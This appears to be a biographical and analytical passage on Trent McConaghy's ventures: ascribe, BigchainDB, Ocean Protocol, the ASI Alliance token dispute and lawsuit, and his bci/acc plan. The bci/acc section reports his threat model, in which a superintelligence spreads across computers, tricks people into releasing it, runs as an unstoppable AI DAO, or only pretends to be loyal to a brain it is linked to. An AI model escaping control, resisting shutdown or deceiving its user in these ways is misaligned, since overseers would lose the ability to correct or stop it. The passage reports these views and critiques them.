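A non-fungible token (NFT) is a blockchain token that represents one particular item and isn't interchangeable with other tokens. ascribe's numbered editions fit this definition fairly well, although the term was not yet in use and McConaghy and Holtzman explicitly rejected the idea that the value lay in the coins themselves.

| Date | Project |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Yoni Assia proposes "colored coins", bitcoins marked to stand for other assets |
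| Autumn 2013 | ascribe writes its first ownership claims to Bitcoin |
| May 2014 | McCoy records *Quantum* on Namecoin and sells it to Anil Dash for $4 |
| September 2014 | Nili Lerner issues art tokens as colored coins |
| Autumn 2014 | ascribe starts a private test |
| November 2014 | Rhea Myers turns her soul into a token on two blockchains |
| Early 2015 | ascribe opens to the public |

The ascribe dates come from CoinDesk's *How Ascribe Uses Bitcoin Tech to Help Underserved Artists* (2015), which draws on an interview with McConaghy, and most of the other dates come from Bankless' *Historical NFTs*. Guinness World Records' *First NFT* lists *Quantum* as the first NFT, and Judge Cott also called it the first in the New York case *Free Holdings Inc. v. Kevin McCoy and Sotheby's, Inc* (2023). McCoy and Dash publicly demonstrated their system, Monegraph, about eight months before ascribe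 opened.

ascribe was therefore early, but it was not the first public platform. If the 2013 date is right, its experiments came before *Quantum*, though this rests on the company's own account. Its more distinctive contribution was to combine numbered editions with a contract. Many later NFT sales lacked clear terms, and when the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) reported on the market with the US patent office, it recognized concerns that buyers and sellers didn't know which rights were involved.

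### How ascribe ended

By early May 2015, ascribe had more than 600 users and 2,500 registrations. When it announced BigchainDB less than a year later, it had close to 4,000 artists and more than 20 connected marketplaces and services, according to Brave New Coin's *Ascribe announces BigChainDB, a scalable blockchain database*. These numbers are respectable for a young art service, but they measure sign-ups, not sales.

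Bitcoin's transaction capacity was the technical limit. In its closing notice, ascribe (2018) recalled a marketplace that handled 100,000 photos a day, about as many as Bitcoin's total daily transactions at the time. Although that was only 1.2 photos per second, this one customer would have doubled the traffic on a network that people already considered clogged.

ascribe stopped accepting uploads and transfers on 3 September 2018 and gave users until the same day to download their artworks. It promised to publish the rest of its code so that artists and institutions could run their own versions.

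McConaghy and Holtzman had claimed that users would keep their rights and records "even if ascribe completely disappeared". After the closure, this held for the Bitcoin transactions, which still exist, but much less for what owners need to make use of them. Bitcoin stored only hashes of the artworks, so an owner needs the exact original file to match a work to its record. The owner also needs a copy of the terms of service to explain what the transfer meant.

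### BigchainDB and the million writes

To address the scaling problem, McConaghy and his colleagues proposed in BigchainDB to start with a large distributed database and add the features of a blockchain. Every full Bitcoin node stores and checks every transaction, so adding nodes makes the network more robust but no faster. A large distributed database divides its data among many machines, so each extra machine adds capacity.

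The first version, published in February 2016, ran on RethinkDB, an open-source database. Users signed their transactions with private keys, as on Bitcoin, and the system grouped these transactions into blocks. A fixed group of computers then checked each block and voted on it, and a majority vote made it valid. Blocks could go into the database before the voting finished, which saved time. Each block also referred to earlier ones by hash, so later changes could be detected.

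In his conference abstract *BigchainDB*, McConaghy wrote that the database could handle one million writes per second and store petabytes of data, with delays of less than a second. IBTimes UK's *Meet BigchainDB* put the million writes in its headline, and insideBIGDATA's *BigchainDB and RethinkDB Partner to Enhance and Expand Blockchain Capabilities* repeated the number in April 2016, when the two companies announced their partnership.

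Besides storing records, which is the easy part, a blockchain must let organizations that don't trust each other agree that a record is valid and be sure that no member can remove it later. The first version of BigchainDB did this poorly because its voting computers all relied on one shared database. Anyone who gained administrative control of that database could delete everything, regardless of the votes.

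A Byzantine fault tolerant system keeps working even when some of its members lie or send conflicting messages, not just when they crash. According to its early documentation, BigchainDB lacked this property. The team planned to add it as an option and expected it to slow the software severely when turned on. They also noted that none of the big databases used in industry had it.

That was a weak defence. A bank or retailer usually runs its database on machines it controls, so it has little need to guard against dishonest members. People choose a blockchain because its members are independent, and it should mainly protect them from members who are dishonest.

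BigchainDB 2.0, released in 2018, fixed the problem by giving each node its own complete MongoDB database and using a program called Tendermint to get the nodes to agree on the order of transactions. Tendermint needs at least 3*f* + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, so a network of four can tolerate one. An administrator could still damage the data on one node, but the other copies would be unaffected. According to BigchainDB's later documentation, even an administrator can't transfer somebody else's assets without the owner's private key.

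BigchainDB 2.0 gave up the original idea. Every node stored and processed everything, so new nodes added no capacity, and the figure of a million writes no longer applied. It was a sounder blockchain than the first version, but much more like other blockchains for known groups of members.

The founders also planned a public network, the Interplanetary Database (IPDB), with nodes run by independent organizations. It reached the test network stage but never became the widely used public database they had hoped for. The BigchainDB code is still open source. Its main developers moved on to Ocean Protocol, and a later group using the IPDB name adapted the code into a separate project called Planetmint.

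### Ocean Protocol: selling access to a dataset

Pon and McConaghy started Ocean Protocol in 2017. They argued that a few large companies held most of the data useful for training AI, while many smaller organizations had valuable data but no safe way to sell it. ascribe's closing notice described Ocean as a continuation of its work, with a system for claiming copyright and licensing at its centre.

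In the version of Ocean released in 2022, a hospital could, for example, sell access to 10,000 lung scans. The hospital publishes a description of the dataset and receives an NFT that gives it control over the listing. It then creates access tokens, called datatokens, and sets a price. One datatoken buys one use of the dataset under the hospital's conditions. The scans stay on the hospital's own server, and the blockchain holds only the description and an encrypted link.

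A researcher buys a datatoken, often with Ocean's own currency, OCEAN, and spends the token. Software on the hospital's side checks the payment and releases the files. This suits weather records or street maps but not medical scans, because the researcher could copy the scans and pass them on.

Ocean's answer, introduced in 2020, is compute-to-data. The researcher sends an algorithm to run on a computer that the hospital controls and receives only the output, such as a trained model or a table of averages. The hospital can sell the use of the scans many times without giving anyone a copy.

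The hospital still has to decide which algorithms to allow. A malicious program could hide whole scans in its output, and even a model trained without malicious intent may memorize parts of its training data. Ocean lets publishers approve a list of trusted algorithms, but someone with the right skills has to inspect them. Datatokens also have the same limit as earlier blockchain records, since they can't prove that the patients agreed to the sale.

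### Data sales and token trading

Ocean's activity is hard to measure because people could make money from its tokens without using any data. When its marketplace opened in October 2020, each dataset could have a trading pool in which people exchanged its datatokens for OCEAN. A buyer might want the data or just expect the price to rise. Some publishers sold their own tokens into these pools and left other investors with worthless ones. Ocean later removed the pools from its marketplace and used fixed prices.

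Ocean then ran a programme called Data Farming, which paid weekly rewards in OCEAN to people who locked up tokens in support of datasets with high sales. This encouraged publishers to buy their own data to collect the reward. Ocean called this "wash consuming" and limited the rewards to make it less profitable. Total sales from this period are still poor evidence of how many people wanted the data. The price or trading volume of OCEAN is worse evidence, because most trades involve no dataset.

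Predictoor, which Ocean launched in 2023, sells easily checked forecasts of whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall in the next five minutes or hour. Forecasters predict a direction and stake OCEAN tokens on it. Subscribers see the combined forecast, weighted by stake, and can use it for trading.

For example, Ana stakes 20 OCEAN on a rise, Ben stakes 40 on a rise, and Carl stakes 40 on a fall. The combined forecast is 60 percent in favour of a rise. If subscribers have paid 8 OCEAN for this period and the price rises, Carl loses his 40. Ana and Ben get their stakes back and split the 48 OCEAN from Carl and the subscribers in proportion to what they staked, so Ana gains 16 and Ben gains 32 before fees.

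The rule gives people a reason to stake more when they are confident and to stop if they are usually wrong. In this example, five-sixths of the winnings came from another forecaster, and only the 8 OCEAN came from a sale. If the same three people repeated their bets every five minutes, they would stake 28,800 OCEAN a day even with no customers, and a volume figure that included those stakes would look high.

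Predictoor's subscription sales include purchases funded by Ocean itself. From late 2023, Ocean set aside 37,000 OCEAN a week, which an automated buyer spent on the forecasts. This money rewarded accuracy and helped the service get started. Purchases by outside traders would be the best sign of demand, but finding them requires subtracting the project's own purchases from the total.

### Token engineering

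McConaghy began thinking about such incentives more generally before Ocean opened its marketplace. In essays from 2018, he called for "token engineering", which meant designing token systems with the methods engineers use for circuits or bridges. Other researchers, including Michael Zargham, helped develop it into a field with its own courses and software.

The idea drew heavily on his optimization work. An evolutionary algorithm steers its candidates only by scoring them, and McConaghy argued that a blockchain influences people in much the same way, because it can't order them around but can pay them for certain results. Bitcoin pays for computing work that secures the network, and people have devoted enormous amounts of computing power and electricity to that work.

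He recommended that designers write down their goals and constraints, try a known design first, and simulate it before real money is involved. His team built a simulator for this and named it TokenSPICE, after the circuit simulator SPICE. It models buyers, publishers and speculators as simple programs that trade with one another.

The comparison with circuits is limited because SPICE relies on careful measurements of transistors, and nobody has an equally good model of speculators, who can also read the rules and look for ways around them. McConaghy already knew of a similar problem with evolved circuits that "cheat". Publishers exploited Data Farming in the same way by buying their own datasets. After discovering this, Ocean added a constraint, as a circuit designer would.

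## The token alliance, the lawsuit and his work now

In March 2024 Ocean joined the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance) with Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and SingularityNET, a blockchain platform for AI led by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The three wanted to build AI infrastructure that no single company controls, and they agreed to share one token. Ocean left after about a year and a half, and a dispute over its tokens led to a lawsuit that names McConaghy as a defendant.

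### One token for three projects

The partners chose Fetch.ai's token, FET, as the common one. Holders of OCEAN and of SingularityNET's AGIX could swap their tokens for FET at fixed rates. Each OCEAN converted to 0.433226 FET. The swap was voluntary and each foundation continued to govern itself, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The partners also renamed FET "ASI", but most exchanges kept the old name.

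The swap tied the two prices together. If OCEAN became much cheaper than 0.433 FET, traders could buy it, convert it and sell the FET at a profit.

By October 2025 holders had converted about 81 percent of all OCEAN to FET, or some 1.14 billion of about 1.41 billion tokens. Roughly 270 million OCEAN remained at 37,334 addresses. More than half of the converted tokens, 661 million, were the "community" tokens at the centre of the dispute. These came from one treasury, so the high conversion rate does not by itself show broad support for the merger.

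### The community tokens

In May 2023 Ocean said it had created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51 percent of the supply, for "community incentives". The tokens went into a multisig, a wallet that moves funds only when several keyholders approve. In April 2024 the three partners wrote in a joint paper that about 700 million OCEAN would still pay for incentive programmes after the merger. Ocean's former partners cite both documents in the ASI Alliance's open letter, *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*.

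According to Ocean, the tokens belonged to OceanDAO, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which is supposed to manage its funds through blockchain programs and token votes. In June 2025 OceanDAO transferred its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity. Bruce Pon is the sole director of Ocean Expeditions and one of several keyholders.

On 1 July 2025 the keyholders converted 661,218,319 OCEAN into 286,456,967.46 FET. This matches the official rate of 0.433226 FET per OCEAN. Ocean has confirmed the conversion, but the two sides disagree about whether the keyholders had the right to make it and to sell the FET afterwards.

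Ocean Protocol Foundation resigned from the alliance on 9 October 2025. It said it wanted independent funding and a separate token. It also promised to use part of the profits from spin-off companies to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens. Ocean later said, according to Forkast, that pressure from Fetch.ai to convert tokens had prompted the exit.

Bubblemaps (2025), a company that traces tokens between blockchain wallets, published its findings on 21 October. The keyholders had split the FET among many addresses, and by 14 October they had sent nearly 270 million of it, worth $120 million, to the exchange Binance or to a dealer in large private trades, as Unchained reported. Selling is the most likely reason for a deposit at an exchange, but tracing alone can't prove a sale because the blockchain doesn't show what the owner does with the tokens there.

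According to the ASI Alliance letter, Ocean reported that Ocean Expeditions had raised much less, about $22.4 million. If that was the total from selling all 270 million FET, each token sold for about 8 cents, but the Bubblemaps figures imply a market value of about 44 cents. Either Ocean Expeditions had sold only a fraction of the tokens for cash, or the $22.4 million leaves out some of the proceeds.

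### What each side says

Humayun Sheikh, the chief executive of Fetch.ai, accused Ocean of selling tokens it had promised to the community. He offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who signed for OceanDAO's wallet. In a calmer and more useful letter, the alliance asked which votes authorized the conversion and the sales, who chose the keyholders, and who ultimately benefits from Ocean Expeditions. It also proposed an independent review.

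Okoth (2025) wrote in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* that Ocean called Sheikh's statements "false, misleading, and libelous". Ocean mainly argues that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, so neither owed the alliance anything. It also says that Fetch.ai has broken the agreement by failing to put 110.9 million FET into the contract that carries out the swap. That amount would convert about 256 million OCEAN, nearly all that remains.

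Ocean has a good point about ownership. The 2024 paper set the tokens aside for Ocean's own incentive programmes and did not give them to the partners. Under the merger, every OCEAN holder was also invited to convert their tokens. But the tokens' purpose was public in the paper, and a separate legal entity doesn't explain why the keyholders could use them differently. If OceanDAO was independent and its members approved the change, a record of their vote would be the best evidence.

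The damage to FET is also in dispute. Ocean blames the fall in FET's price on the wider market and on sales by its partners, and the available prices partly support this. FET traded at about 26 cents on 21 October 2025, and Okoth reported a fall of 92 percent from its March high, which implies a peak of roughly $3.26. Bubblemaps' valuation of the converted tokens implies a price of about 67 cents around 1 July, so most of the fall came before the keyholders had any of this FET to sell. Heavy selling could still have contributed to the later drop of about 60 percent, from 67 to 26 cents.

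### Fetch Compute v. Pon

On 4 November 2025, the Fetch.ai company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The case is *Fetch Compute, Inc., et al. v. Bruce Pon, et al.*, number 1:25-cv-09210. The defendants are Ocean Protocol Foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, and Bruce Pon, Christina Pon and Trent McConaghy, whom the plaintiffs describe as Ocean's co-founders.

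The plaintiffs allege that the defendants misled token holders about OceanDAO's autonomy and the purpose of the community tokens. They say the defendants sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the amount in circulation, and drove down its price. Their claims include fraud, conspiracy, breach of contract and promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable because someone relied on it. They want damages and the return of any profits, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*.

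These claims rest heavily on Ocean's public statements, so arguing that Ocean Expeditions never signed the merger agreement is not a complete defence. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that Ocean's posts and papers amounted to binding promises or deliberate deception. CryptoSlate reports that McConaghy is a defendant but describes no separate act by him.

Preston Byrne, a lawyer for Ocean Protocol Foundation, told CryptoSlate that the suit "seems designed for consumption on social media". In February 2026 the founders and an associated organization asked the Manhattan court to dismiss it. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* reports that they argued the court has no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over a decentralized organization. McConaghy lives in Berlin.

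A dismissal on these grounds would not decide whether the allegations are true, and the plaintiffs might be able to sue elsewhere. Judge Dale E. Ho is assigned to the case. As of late May 2026, Law360 listed no coverage of it after the February request, and no later ruling is known.

### McConaghy's present work

Ocean Protocol still listed McConaghy as a co-founder in November 2025, after it left the alliance. His CoinDesk biography from earlier that year lists his current projects as Predictoor, the price-forecasting service, and bci/acc, his campaign to speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). BCIs read brain signals so that a person can control a computer by thinking, and some also send signals back to the brain.

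McConaghy now describes the brain work as his main focus, and he is developing it inside Ocean. He spoke about it at the Web3 Summit in July 2025. Since 2026, he has also listed himself as an adviser to the California Institute for Machine Consciousness.

His interest in BCIs is much older than Ocean. In the 1990s he tried a finger sensor that was supposed to let people steer a skier in a video game by thought, and he hit about 70 percent of the poles. He bought other devices over the years, but found their signals too poor to build a company on.

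### The case for bci/acc

McConaghy published the plan as an essay in January 2024 and explained it at length in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*). The name is a variation on "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological development.

McConaghy forecasts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will arrive within three to ten years. He thinks it might take as little notice of people as people take of ants when they make plans. He doesn't claim to know how likely this is, but his argument requires only a reasonable chance.

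McConaghy next rejects the usual responses. He answers each one briefly in his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and he expanded on several of these answers in the interview.

| Response | McConaghy's reply |
|---|---|
| Slow AI down | Any country or company that carried on could dominate the others |
| Lock it up and unplug it if it misbehaves | It would spread itself over many computers, or trick someone into releasing it |
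| Accept it as the next step in evolution | People want a role in the future |
| Let everyone build it, so that many AIs keep each other in check | AI could still overtake people |
| Add safeguards to a finished AI | Users will keep finding ways around them |

The reply about unplugging goes back to his 2016 essay on AI DAOs, in which he imagined AI systems that run on blockchains and own themselves. Such a system could hold money and other resources, and nobody could turn it off while enough computers kept the blockchain running. He also first published his idea of BCIs as an answer to superintelligence in 2016. In his later slides, *bci/acc*, he added that a blockchain program is sovereign only if it has no governance. OceanDAO's treasury was never sovereign by that test, because a few keyholders could move it.

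His argument against slowing down is the weakest of these replies. He points out that nuclear weapons still exist after decades of disarmament talks. But treaties helped shrink the American and Soviet arsenals without abolishing them. A partial or temporary slowdown of AI could also be worthwhile, and it would help his own plan, since he thinks people are losing the race.

He argues that if nobody can stop superintelligence or reliably control it, people have to become more capable themselves. One way would be to copy a whole mind into a computer, but scientists don't know how. Brain-computer interfaces already exist, so he regards them mainly as an engineering problem.

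He imagines each person with a silicon "co-processor" that offers at least a hundred times the brain's storage and computing power. The obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between the brain and the co-processor each second. Implants offer more bandwidth than sensors outside the skull, but they require surgery and regulatory approval.

McConaghy would therefore start with wearable products that ordinary people want. One example is silent messaging, in which a person composes a text by thought or eye movement and reads the reply on a pair of glasses. He expects that users will want faster connections and that this demand will gradually make implants acceptable. Jim Rutt, the interviewer, doubted that anyone would wear a bulky device to send slow messages. McConaghy agreed that a product would have to be five or ten times better at something, and said he didn't know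 which product would succeed.

He also sees the co-processor as a way to keep AI loyal to people. It would start out much weaker than the brain and grow only as the connection improved, with the brain constantly correcting it. It might eventually be a thousand times more powerful than the brain, but he hopes it would still feel like part of the same person, as a bicycle does to its rider. When the body died, the person could carry on in silicon.

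### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

Critics of this kind of plan argue that a faster connection would help very little. A researcher interviewed for the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* says that people can already read faster than they can understand, and type faster than they can make meaningful decisions. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an online essay that also favours brain enhancement, likewise thinks the limit is human thinking speed. The commenter expects enhanced people to keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would improve rapidly while brains stayed much the same. The combination would soon be effectively an AI system.

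Neither critic was addressing McConaghy, but in the interview he had an answer to the point about bandwidth. He said he thinks much faster than he can speak, so language holds him back. His better example is a mental picture, which takes many words to describe and loses detail in the description. If a device could read the picture directly, two people could converse in images.

This shows that a BCI could make some communication faster, but not that people could keep pace with a superintelligence, because even a perfect connection would carry thoughts only as fast as the brain produces them. The same limit affects McConaghy's plan for keeping the co-processor loyal. A brain can check the work of a machine about as powerful as itself, but only a tiny part of the work of one a thousand times more powerful. Once the machine was that powerful, its loyalty would depend on habits it had picked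 up earlier, and McConaghy offers this only as a hope.

Rutt raised the related problem that an AI that has to stay in step with a human brain may fall behind one that doesn't. McConaghy accepted the risk and replied that people still control most of the world's resources, which gives them a head start. Rutt suggested chess as a precedent, saying that teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for about 18 years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. McConaghy compared this with his first company, where the software's circuits improved once designers had more control over the search. The teams eventually lost their advantage in chess, and Rutt warned that the benefit of working with AI might last less than two years.

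Rutt also asked whether a hostile superintelligence could use the connection to manipulate its owner. McConaghy replied that people can't be hacked by something that is part of them, but conceded that an AI might only pretend to be part of them.

Time may be the hardest constraint. McConaghy's forecast, counted from early 2024, is that superintelligence will arrive between 2027 and 2034. Another commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI, had come to expect substantial enhancement of human intelligence to take 50 to 75 years. Part of the reason was that medical research aims to cure disease rather than improve healthy people. The commenter thought delaying AI would be easier than speeding up the brain research.

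Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had put its first device in a person shortly before the interview and is also starting with medical uses. Subsense, a start-up that wants to avoid surgery by having people inhale nanoparticles, has raised $27 million and hopes to sell to consumers eventually. In September 2026 it was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed to the press was a non-working mock-up, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).
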